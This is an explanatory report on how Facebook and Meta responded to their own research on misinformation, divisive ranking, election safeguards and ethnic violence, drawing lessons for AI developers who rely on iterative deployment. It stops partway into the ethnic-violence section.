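# How social media platforms handled their own research on harm, and what it implies for AI developers

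## What the platforms studied and how the findings became public

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok are free services that show each user a personalized feed of posts and sell advertising space in it. The companies that run them also do or pay for internal harm research, which studies the damage their own products may do to users or society. Since 2021, leaks and lawsuits have made an unusual amount of this research public. Most of it comes from Facebook, which also owns Instagram and renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Outsiders can now see, at least in part, what the company's managers decided after receiving findings about misinformation, ethnic violence or teenage mental health. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face similar decisions about their own products.

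### How a feed earns money

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion, about 98 per cent, came from ads. Some 3.58 billion people used its apps on an average day that December. Ad revenue is the number of ads shown times their average price. These rose by 12 and 9 per cent over the year, which together give the 22 per cent growth the company reported. The number of ads shown depends on attention, because a user who closes the app sees no more of them. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, companies tune their feeds for longer sessions, more engagement and more return visits because these measures represent the attention they sell.

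Engagement here means measured activity on a product, such as time spent, visits, comments, shares or messages sent. Companies use engagement as a proxy for what they may actually want, such as revenue, happy users or even a healthier public life. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that nobody has a good way to connect those goals to the choice of one post for one person at one moment, while engagement provides feedback on every post.

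Software makes that choice by ranking, which means ordering the posts in a feed by a predicted score. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, by three Facebook managers (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), describes this process for an imaginary user, Juan. When Juan opens the app, the system gathers what his friends, groups and pages have posted since his last visit, typically more than a thousand posts. It runs integrity checks on them, then uses a lightweight model to cut the pool to about 500. Heavier models estimate how likely Juan is to like each post, comment on it or take some other action, and the system combines the estimates into one score. A final pass varies the mix so that he does not get one video after another.

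The combining step is the one to watch. According to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, the core is typically a weighted sum, to which platforms often add hundreds of further terms:

score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(share) + …

From 2018 Facebook tuned its feed to raise "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted count of reactions, comments and shares. Much of the later argument inside the company was about those weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Juan has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's running video and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it, while for a news article the chances are 5 and 3 per cent. If a like and a comment both have weight 1, the video scores higher, 0.11 to 0.08. If an engineer raises the weight of a comment to 10, the article scores higher, 0.35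 to 0.20, even though Juan and the posts are the same.

Ranking of this kind is commercially effective. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which some users got a roughly chronological feed instead, and their time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram, on average, over the following three months. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a description that the company updated in June 2026, still lists predicted viewing time, likes and shares among the main inputs.

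### Who studies harm, and who decides

Platforms test changes to the feed with A/B tests, which give a changed product to randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. In a launch review, managers then decide whether to ship the change, based largely on its measured effect on company metrics. Cunningham and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, say the typical launch experiment lasts one to two weeks. Teams may also have goals that they measure over six to twelve months by comparing users who received the new features with a group who never did.

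The measured effect of a ranking change can reverse when the test runs longer. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks watch time was down by 0.5 per cent, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to the comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the opposite experiment, removing some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active overall than other users. These are only two examples, and both measure activity rather than harm. Still, a manager who judges a safety change on two weeks of data may well see activity fall and miss the later commercial benefit.

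Several kinds of employee produce the research. Survey researchers ask users about their experience, such as whether a given post was "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Data scientists compare the answers with logs of what the ranking did. In one internal Facebook analysis from 2020, they found that posts with very high reach drew more "bad for the world" answers than average. Integrity teams, which work to reduce harmful content and abuse, build tools to detect such content and propose changes to the product. Someone responsible for growth or for the whole product normally makes the final decision, weighing these employees' findings and proposals against other things.

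### How the documents came out

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist Facebook fired in the autumn of 2020, accused the company that year of ignoring fake accounts that undermined foreign elections. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had joined the company's civic integrity team in 2019, disclosed much more. She left in May 2021, after Facebook had dissolved the team, and took thousands of pages of internal documents with her.

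The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on the internal documents in September 2021, in a series called the Facebook Files. The central finding, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Wall Street Journal publishes the Facebook Files* (2021), was that Facebook knew "in acute detail" of flaws in its platforms that caused harm. Haugen revealed her identity on television on 3 October and testified two days later at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing, *Protecting Kids Online* (2021). Haugen (2021) wrote in *Statement of Frances Haugen* that Facebook's products "harm children, stoke division, weaken our democracy and much more".

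Her disclosures also went to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, and her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies. A consortium of news organisations obtained those copies and began publishing in late October, according to the Associated Press report *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (Ortutay, 2021). This second round of reporting is known as the Facebook Papers. Because the Files and the Papers draw on the same leak, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

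Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, testified to the Senate in November 2023 about Instagram and teenagers, and two former Meta researchers testified in September 2025 about studies of children in virtual reality. By then the courts had become the main way internal research reached the public. From 2023, US states, school districts and families pursued claims against Meta and other platforms over harm to young people. In the discovery stage of these lawsuits, each side had to hand over relevant internal documents, and some of that material became public between 2023 and 2026 in complaints, briefs and trial exhibits. In August 2026 Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general to resolve litigation over teenage mental health, with payments of up to about $18.59 billion, according to its third-quarter results (Meta, 2026).

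### What each kind of source can show

Haugen chose which documents to leak, and she has been open about how she did it. She decided to gather them "in a systematic way", as she put it in The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage?*, and to take enough that nobody could doubt they were real. Facebook replied that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions about the company. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors there was a "coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents", according to Vanian (2021) in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple*.

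The objection weakens some claims much more than others. A leaked study can prove that researchers told the company something on a certain date, but not that the study was typical or that no colleague had found the reverse. But Facebook held the other millions of documents and was free to publish any that would have corrected the picture. In late September 2021 it did release some of its research on Instagram and teenagers, along with its complaint that journalists had mischaracterised the work.

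The leaked material also varies in type, and includes research reports, draft presentations for senior managers and employee discussions on internal message boards. An employee's angry post is good evidence that someone raised a concern, but rather weak evidence that the concern was justified.

Plaintiffs' briefs draw on more documents than any leaker could reach, because discovery compels a company to hand over even those it would rather keep private. But lawyers write briefs to win. They quote the sentences that help their case, often while the rest of the exhibit is sealed, and their assertions remain claims until a court rules on them. Those claims should be presented alongside the company's response. Trial testimony is somewhat more reliable, because witnesses give it under oath and the other side can cross-examine them.

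Company statements defend the company, but some are more reliable than others. Companies are legally liable for the results they report to investors, so those reports are a good source for figures. Engineering posts tend to describe accurately how a system is built but leave out the details that would settle an argument. Lada and colleagues, for example, name "long-term value" as the feed's aim and say that surveys help measure it, but they publish no weights, so a reader cannot tell how much a survey answer counts relative to a predicted comment. Even the academic literature is less independent than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues take many of their Facebook examples from an archive of Haugen's documents.

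Few of the underlying studies are public in full, with their samples, questions and response rates. The record therefore provides much better evidence of what a company knew and what it did next than of how much harm its product caused.

### Telling a fix from a patch

Here, a fix is a lasting change, applied by default, that measurably reduces the harm the research found. A cosmetic patch is a change a company announces as a remedy but which is optional, little used, temporary or without measured effect on the harm. Suppression means stopping, hiding, narrowing or discrediting research because of what it shows or may show. Readers can sort most cases with five questions.

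1. *Is the change on by default?* Facebook's "Show less" button is not: a user has to find it and press it, and by Meta's own description the press lowers the ranking of similar posts only temporarily. As one control among many it is harmless. As the answer to a finding about harm it would be a patch.
2. *Does it last?* Break-the-glass measures, temporary emergency settings that slow the spread of risky content during a crisis, may work very well and still fail here once the company turns them off.
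3. *How many people use it?* Controls over ranking often have low usage rates, Cunningham and colleagues report, although the people who do use them give useful signals about quality. Companies can count users of a setting easily, so silence about the number is itself a little informative.
4. *Did anyone measure the effect on the harm?* A count of deleted posts or newly launched tools does not answer this.
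5. *Did the research continue?* If the company ended the study, or barred its authors from the data, the reason it gave at the time is the thing to look for.

The fourth question is hard to answer because the effects can be too small to measure. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking can alter how many users report an experience such as harassment, but seldom shift well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. When a company finds no effect on well-being, the change may have done nothing, or the test may have been too small or too short. Such a result is a reason not to call the change a fix, but it does not prove that the company was pretending to address the harm.

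Suppression is the most serious of the three charges and the hardest to establish, because it depends on motive, and companies also end studies because of cost, privacy law or a reorganisation. The other two charges concern the product rather than the research, so a company can ship a patch and still suppress the study behind it.

Sometimes the researchers keep their jobs and data, but the company doesn't change the product. This is inaction, and it should be treated as a separate category. Facebook denied that it was a pattern, telling Ortutay that it "does not conduct research and then systematically and willfully ignore it". Zuckerberg argued instead that many of these choices involved trade-offs between social values, such as free expression and less harmful content. His argument is reasonable for some proposals, since a rule that demotes angry political posts will also demote some justified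 anger. It is weaker where the drawback managers weighed was a drop in engagement, so the recorded reasons for a decision matter as much as the decision.

### Why AI developers enter the question

Many AI developers favour iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps so that developers and society can learn from each release and correct faults. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has defended the practice for years. The argument is roughly that some harms appear only when real people use a system, and early, limited releases reveal those harms while they are still small. The developer then notices and corrects them before the next, more powerful release.

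Most of this process consists of learning what is wrong, but the last step requires the developer to be willing to fix it. A developer can know exactly what is wrong and still not fix it if doing so would mean losing users or revenue, or letting a rival get ahead. Iterative deployment is a safety strategy only if developers usually fix the problems they find.

Social media companies offer a large and well-documented test of releasing products in steps, looking for harm and correcting it. They ran randomised experiments on millions of people as they released their products, and they employed staff to look for damage. The Facebook Files indicate that the companies did find harm, at least some of the time, so the remaining question is how they responded. Meta's case is hardly an analogy, since the company now builds large AI models itself.

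The test is biased toward failures, because leakers and plaintiffs look for them and have little to publish about a harm that a company found and quietly fixed. Such fixes may well exist. Cunningham and colleagues note that most platforms put substantial weight on the quality of posts in their ranking, giving up some engagement, at least in the short run, to show people better material. The platforms do this for several reasons, including advertisers, regulators, the hope of keeping users longer, and ethics.

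## Misinformation and divisive posts: how the engagement target decided which fixes shipped

In January 2018 Zuckerberg told Facebook's product managers to change the feed's goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) promised users more posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions". The company measured its progress by counting "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Over the next three years its own researchers traced a good deal of anger and falsehood in the feed to this metric and proposed fixes. Those that lowered engagement tended to ship late, in weaker form, or not at all, although fear of Republican politicians seems to have stopped several others.

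### How the new target worked

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. He cited research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive, found in the company's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, original posts had been declining for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Both motives may well have been sincere.

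Facebook built the first version in just over a month, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report based on Haugen's documents. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments in which some people's posts had received extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts those people would then write. So the weights partly reflect what keeps people posting. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research institute, told CNN that the surveys seemed limited because the document doesn't mention asking about the content of the posts or comments.

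On the resulting scale, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words). The company then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for fellow members of a group and 0.3 for strangers.

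Applied to the feed's predictions, the reported weights give a ranking score that looks roughly like this:

score = 1 · P(like) + 5 · P(reaction) + 5 · P(plain reshare) + 30 · P(significant comment) + …

As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the feed is choosing between a friend's photo of a new puppy and a post about local politics that makes people angry.

| Post | Like (×1) | Reaction (×5) | Plain reshare (×5) | Significant comment (×30) | Score |
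|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy photo | 20% → 0.20 | 2% → 0.10 | 0.5% → 0.025 | 0.5% → 0.15 | 0.475 |
| Angering post | 3% → 0.03 | 4% → 0.20 | 2% → 0.10 | 2% → 0.60 | 0.93 |

If every action counted the same, the photo would score about twice as high as the angering post, because people are far more likely to interact with it. The MSI weights reverse that ratio. Most of the angering post's score comes from comments, and a five-word comment calling the author a liar adds the same 30 points as a five-word congratulation.

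If the angering post comes from a stranger, the closeness multiplier lowers its score to 0.28, and the photo ranks above it again. But once a friend reshares the post, people who reply are replying to the friend, so the discount for strangers probably no longer applies. Facebook also added a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank high in one person's feed because of the arguments it was likely to start among friends of friends.

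### What the researchers found

The change did what the company wanted. Tests in August 2018 indicated that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. According to an internal note from November 2019, which Metz also describes, the change increased revenue too.

Complaints arrived within months. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official about a post on the faults of white people. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race, while the company's pieces on self-care and animals got little attention. Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But that November a Facebook researcher found that links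 to BuzzFeed with more negative comments got more clicks. The researcher also checked 13 other publishers and domains and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. An infuriating headline could produce both the comments and the clicks, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other, but it does mean that a publisher could earn more by infuriating readers.

Political parties had noticed as well. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent. Spanish parties described being stuck in negative campaigning, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Politicians have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, but parties with no common interest gave much the same account in very different countries.

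The best evidence came from Facebook's own logs. Data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality civic news, civic and health misinformation, and anti-vaccine posts. Other researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Facebook's ranking gave extra weight to both angry reactions and reshares.

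Angry clicks were concentrated on a small set of bad posts, and the extra weight on reactions lifted those posts in particular. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a commentary objecting that the weight mostly promoted posts people loved, because users clicked "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". That ratio matches the leaked figures of 11 billion "love" clicks and 429 million "angry" clicks a week, but it describes the average post, and the harm was in the small set that drew the angry clicks.

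Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. This is true, but the researchers had not claimed that Facebook started the divisions. They had found that its ranking rewarded divisive posts. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* recalls that in May 2020 the company listed the switch towards friends and family among its efforts against polarisation, although the parties' complaints had been in an internal report for a year.

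Facebook could move quickly when MSI hurt the business. In April 2018, three months after launch, it noticed the new ranking was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, it was using a mix of MSI and more video in 11 countries.

### Who had to approve a remedy

Employees interviewed for KQED's *Mark Zuckerberg's Big Blind Spot and the Conflict Within Facebook* (2017) said that anyone suggesting a change to Facebook's feed had to bring a detailed analysis of how it would affect engagement.

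*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that every significant integrity change to the ranking also needed approval from engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments. Staff called the process "Eat Your Veggies". Lindsey Shepard, who helped to set it up, said it addressed a reasonable worry that engineers might let their own politics into the product. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, said he was trying to bring discipline and rigour to the vetting. The worry had some factual basis. In the United States the far right had a larger network of accounts and publishers than the far left, so even a neutral rule against clickbait reduced the reach of conservative posts more.

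A 2017 proposal called "Sparing Sharing" went through this process. Engagement-based ranking gives a person who reacts to 1,500 posts far more influence than one who reacts to 15, and Facebook's most active accounts were unusually partisan. Some were on the site for 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. The feed's integrity team, under Carlos Gomez Uribe, wanted to reduce the spread of posts favoured by the most active accounts. Kaplan and others objected that this would be unfair to publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but cut the proposal's weighting by 80 per cent. This weakened version does not count as a fix, because there is no reported measurement of its effect.

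A task force called Common Ground looked for ways to make conversations between opponents less hostile, for instance by recommending a wider range of groups. In 2018 it warned that some of its own proposals were "antigrowth", and Facebook later disbanded it. People who knew Kaplan's views said he found efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic". The reported motives are mixed and Facebook kept its integrity teams, so this looks more like inaction than suppression.

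### What happened to the main proposals

Work on reshares led to one clear fix. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues then focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, weakening that term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in the spring of 2020, according to Hagey and Horwitz. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen (2021), the company's head of integrity, wrote in October 2021 that the change had begun in late 2019 for posts on politics and social issues and was still in force. Whichever date is right, the change lasted, applied by default and was supported by a test of the harm itself.

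The integrity team then asked to extend it to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who presented the proposal to Zuckerberg, wrote in an April 2020 memo about the meeting that he was open to testing but had set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The wording may be hers. Other subjects kept the old ranking, except in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making wider changes. In August 2021, after criticism over the election, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

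The angry reaction took longer to settle, even though it was a matter of changing one number. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, followed the number through the leaked documents. Facebook cut all emoji reactions from five likes to four in 2018. In July 2019 staff proposed reducing the reactions most common on toxic posts to the value of a like, or to nothing. A version of this got as far as a worldwide launch before somebody stopped it at the last minute. "The voice of caution won out", a staff member wrote later, meaning that the company preferred not to treat some emotions as worth less than others. In 2020 the value of every reaction fell to 1.5 likes, and that September the weight of "angry" went to zero. (Metz puts the planned date at about 1 October.)

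Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. This was a fix by this report's definitions, but Facebook made it 14 months after the first proposal. The choice of zero was also partly about appearances. According to a planning document from July 2020, the team had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

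The change was also narrower than it sounds. In the example above, removing the points for angry reactions lowers the angering post's score from 0.93 to 0.73, if the other weights stay the same. It still scores higher than the puppy post because most of its points come from comments. Facebook did stop counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes.

Demotions, which lower the score of posts that the company considers harmful, had a separate fault. Even a permanent demotion that was on by default could be useless against the posts that had spread furthest. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a billion leaves 500 million, which is still enough for the top of the feed.

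Facebook's "P(Bad for the World)" experiment is the clearest case of a measured trade-off. After the 2020 survey analysis, a team trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world", and demoted those posts. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that this reduced objectionable material in the feed, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team wrote that the results were good except for the decrease in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". Facebook approved a second version, which demoted more posts but less strongly. It left more objectionable material in the feed than the first version had, but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

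Facebook's spokesman said that the company never makes a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent. That may be accurate. In this case, no executive needed to veto the original fix, because the team knew which metric mattered and redesigned it before asking for approval. Roose and colleagues do not say how long the tests ran, which matters because early losses from better-quality ranking sometimes reverse after a few months. The approved version was at best a weakened fix. It was a default setting, but there is no reported figure for how much harm it removed.

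Two other proposals from 2020 met political objections. "Correct the record" would have told users when they had interacted with false news, as Facebook already did for people who had shared misinformation about Covid-19. Policy executives vetoed the extension because the notices would have gone mostly to people who shared stories from right-wing sites, according to two people who knew of the discussions. Facebook used a tool to demote "hate bait", meaning posts that break no rule but attract floods of hateful comments, in groups but not on pages, reportedly for the same reason. Rosen denied both accounts. He said that the correction notices had worked less well than hoped, and that trolls could have used the hate bait tool to damage a page by filling it with abuse. The risk from trolls is a real design problem, but an outsider can't judge the claim about the notices without the test results.

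### Emergency measures around the 2020 election

Facebook's civic integrity team had meanwhile developed 63 break-the-glass measures in case of trouble at the US presidential election of November 2020. Most of what is known about them comes from *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a leaked draft by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack. The committee never published it. Jackson, who helped write the draft, points out in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (2024) that the draft gives dates for only 12 of the 63 measures.

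In the table NEQ stands for "news ecosystem quality", a secret score that Facebook gave to news publishers.

| Measure | Switched on, 2020 | Switched off | Back on, 2021 | Off again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | 4 October | stayed on | | |
| Slow the spread of links from new or unknown sites | 9 October | 10 December | not listed | |
| Demote civic videos from low-NEQ news pages | 12 October | stayed on | | |
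| Stop recommending civic groups | 20 October | stayed on | | |
| Demote likely hate speech and incitement in proportion to the system's confidence | from 20 October | 3 December | after 6 January | 25 January |
| End feed boosts for groups unfit to recommend | from 20 October | 7 December | after 6 January | 5 April |
| Freeze comments in groups with much hateful or violent comment | October | 1 December | after 6 January | 29 January |
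| Stop suggesting low-NEQ pages | 22 October | 10 December | after 6 January | 16 February |
| Demote posts predicted to be hate speech at 50% confidence | 5 November | threshold raised to 70% on 9 December | 50% again on 6 January | modified and kept, 25 January |
| Demote posts with keywords about voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | 6 January, for new false claims | 30 January |
| Demote people who repeatedly posted fact-checked falsehoods | 5 November | 3 December | 14 January | 29 January |
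| Demote low-NEQ news and boost high-NEQ news | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January | 16 February |

Facebook had turned off eight of the 12 before supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021 to stop Congress confirming his defeat. It turned seven of the eight back on afterwards, but all seven were off again by early April. The overall count is less certain. The committee's staff wrote that Facebook withdrew at least 34 of the 63, while an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), citing an internal spreadsheet, gives "as many as 22".

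The news-quality measure increased the visibility of large outlets such as CNN and National Public Radio and reduced that of fiercely partisan pages. Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent.

Facebook's defence of the timing is better than its critics usually allow. In his 2021 post, Rosen wrote that the measures existed for moments when a surge of posts might overwhelm the ordinary systems, and that the company withdrew some of them gradually as the signals it watched returned to normal. The committee's staff confirmed that Facebook's metrics for violent incitement were back at their pre-election level by early December. Measures that act on weak automated evidence that a post is harmful also bury a lot of innocent posts, which is tolerable for a month but harder to justify permanently. As Rosen says,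 the responsibility for a riot lies with the rioters and those who incited them.

The defence is weaker on what the company chose not to study. Facebook removed the first "Stop the Steal" group, which claimed that the election had been stolen from Trump, after less than a day, when it had more than 360,000 members. Copies appeared at once, and by the end of November there were 321 such groups, of which Facebook had acted against 43. Facebook had no rule against false claims that an election was stolen, so moderators had to wait for a group to break some other rule. Samidh Chakrabarti, the head of civic integrity, proposed a working group to study the large number of such claims. By his account, Rosen refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action".

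If Chakrabarti quoted Rosen correctly, this was suppression, because Rosen stopped a study over what its findings might lead to. The quotation comes from a complaint about his manager that Chakrabarti sent to human resources after the riot, and the two men were on poor terms. But Brian Fishman, a colleague in charge of counterterrorism policy, also told the committee that he recalled no follow-up to the proposal before 6 January.

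Rosen had already announced, on 2 December, that the civic integrity team would be split up among other teams. *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection* (Riley, 2021) puts the group at about 300 people. The company said it wanted to spread the team's lessons through the organisation, and the documents indicate that managers had discussed the plan since the summer. They also indicate that other departments disliked the team. Rosen had told Chakrabarti that to meet expectations he needed "zero drama" in his work with colleagues. Whatever the motive, Facebook was dispersing its election specialists in the same fortnight that it was deciding, one by one, which of their safeguards to remove. It turned off three of those safeguards too early by mistake, and left them off because the error was "not likely to be obvious" and correcting it wasn't "worth the risk".

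Engagement became part of the debate again after the riot. In February 2021 the growth team "urgently" asked for the removal of all the emergency measures on groups. One of these limited how many people a user could invite to a group. According to an internal assessment, it cut accepted invitations by 16 to 29 per cent and daily active groups by 1 to 2 per cent, with no significant effect on the outcomes the company cared about most. The limit had also slowed 400 people in the first Stop the Steal group on a single day, according to the same assessment. In groups of that kind, 0.3 per cent of members had sent 30 per cent of the invitations, and an average over all groups could easily hide such concentrated harm. Facebook had already lifted the limit on 16 December, and after the review it decided to use it only in emergencies.

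The eight withdrawn measures were temporary and so count as patches. The ones that stayed come much closer to being fixes, and the most interesting of them ended recommendations for civic groups. In a 2016 presentation on German political groups, a Facebook researcher reported that 64 per cent of people who joined extremist groups did so because the company's own tools had recommended the groups. Facebook took four years to introduce a remedy, and did so as an emergency measure that it then left in place.

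The committee's staff wrote that fear of angering Republican politicians, more than any pursuit of engagement, explained Facebook's failure to control what led to 6 January. The documents they cite support this for the Stop the Steal groups and the fact-checking disputes, but not for the ranking changes. Zuckerberg's reported condition on reshares mentioned MSI, and the team that weakened the "bad for the world" model gave sessions as its reason. Fixes had to survive both political and engagement concerns, and each blocked some of them.

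### Experiments with outside researchers

Academics have also tested the feed, and Meta helped with the largest test. It gave $20 million to a project on the 2020 election but did not pay the outside researchers. CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023) reports that Meta gave them nearly all the data they requested. The project published four papers in July 2023.

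The best-known study is Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a random group of consenting users a reverse chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the normal ranking. The study covered more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. The chronological group saw fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources. Surveys detected no change in their political attitudes.

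A second experiment removed reshared posts. Users saw much less from untrustworthy sources, which fits what Facebook's data scientists had said about reshares. They also saw less political news and knew less about it, but their polarisation did not change. A third experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources, again without a detectable effect on attitudes. The remaining paper, which involved no experiment, compared the political news people could have seen, what the algorithm showed them, and what they then engaged with. The gap between liberals and conservatives widened at each step.

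Meta's president of global affairs, Clegg, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the findings added to evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" do little to cause harmful polarisation. Just Security replied that no serious critic had claimed they did so alone. Talia Stroud, who led the academics with Joshua Tucker, said Clegg's comment was "not the statement we would make". The experiments ran for three months at the end of a bitter campaign, which is a short time in which to change anyone's politics. David Garcia of the University of Konstanz added that polarisation is collective, so changing one person's feed while everyone around them keeps the old one can miss most of it. These objections limit what the null results can show, but they don't make those results evidence of harm.

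The experiment also ran through the weeks when the break-the-glass measures were on, so the ranked feed used as the normal condition had been altered. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset to count views of links from more than a thousand news outlets. Around the election, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent. Guess and colleagues had reported that this share was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, without mentioning the emergency changes.

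A rough calculation shows how much this could change the result. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed is 59. If emergency settings had lowered that figure by 24 per cent throughout, it would have been about 78 under ordinary settings, and the advantage of ranking would shrink from 41 per cent to 22. The two studies define untrustworthy sources differently and their dates only partly overlap, so this calculation should not be taken as an estimate. Bagchi and colleagues claim only that a considerable part of the difference may come from the temporary settings. Jackson reports that the original research team stands by its process and results.

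The correction makes Facebook's everyday ranking look worse, but it also suggests that Facebook could noticeably reduce exposure to unreliable news within weeks whenever it chose to.

Turning ranking off is not much of a remedy either. In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost entirely removed it for 0.05 per cent of users. Those users hid 50 per cent more posts and engaged much less, but the company made more money from them, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Facebook kept the ranking anyway, so it was evidently protecting engagement rather than maximising short-term revenue, presumably because people who stop commenting eventually stop visiting.

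Evidence from X, formerly Twitter, suggests that engagement ranking in general has this problem. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* summarises a study by computer scientists at Cornell and Berkeley, who found that X's algorithm amplified posts expressing strong emotion, especially anger. The political posts it selected also made readers think worse of people on the other side. The Meta experiments tested for a similar change and found none, though they altered a different feed in a different way.

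### The retreat from moderation

After 2021 Facebook went beyond adjusting weights and showed people much less news of every kind. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracks 40 news organisations using data on 5.2 million posts and 7.9 billion user reactions. Reactions to their posts fell by 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to 21 non-news pages rose. Low-quality outlets lost the most. Reactions are an indirect measure of views, and 21 pages is a small comparison group, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to changing tastes.

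This was a crude remedy for misinformation because it reduced the reach of good sources along with bad ones, and the reshare experiment had already linked less political news to less political knowledge. It was also temporary. After four years of lower visibility for unreliable outlets, Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and rely on notes written by users, and it stopped holding back political content.

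The end of fact-checking in the United States affects more than the labels on posts. Several earlier remedies required a fact-checker's verdict, including the penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news and the demotion of users who had posted several fact-checked falsehoods. The change to downstream MSI and the zero weight for angry reactions don't depend on these verdicts and could in principle continue.

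Reactions to news rose again after the 2025 change. The data end on 13 February, about five weeks after the announcement, so they show the initial rebound but not the level at which reactions settled.

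## Ethnic violence: how warnings met a shortage of staff and language coverage

In most of the disputes over the feed, researchers had a remedy ready and managers weakened or rejected it. In Myanmar, Ethiopia and India, however, there was seldom a remedy for them to reject, because Facebook had too few people who could read the posts and often no software that could process them. The failure came from how managers had divided safety staff and tools among countries before a crisis began.

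### Why some countries went without protection

Platforms find dangerous posts in two main ways. Users report a post and a human reviewer judges it, or a classifier (software trained on examples that people have labelled) predicts that the post breaks a rule. Both need people who know the language, either to review posts or to label examples. Building a classifier for Burmese presumably costs about as much as building one for a language with many more speakers and richer advertisers, so a company that weighs cost against revenue will tend to build the Burmese one late.

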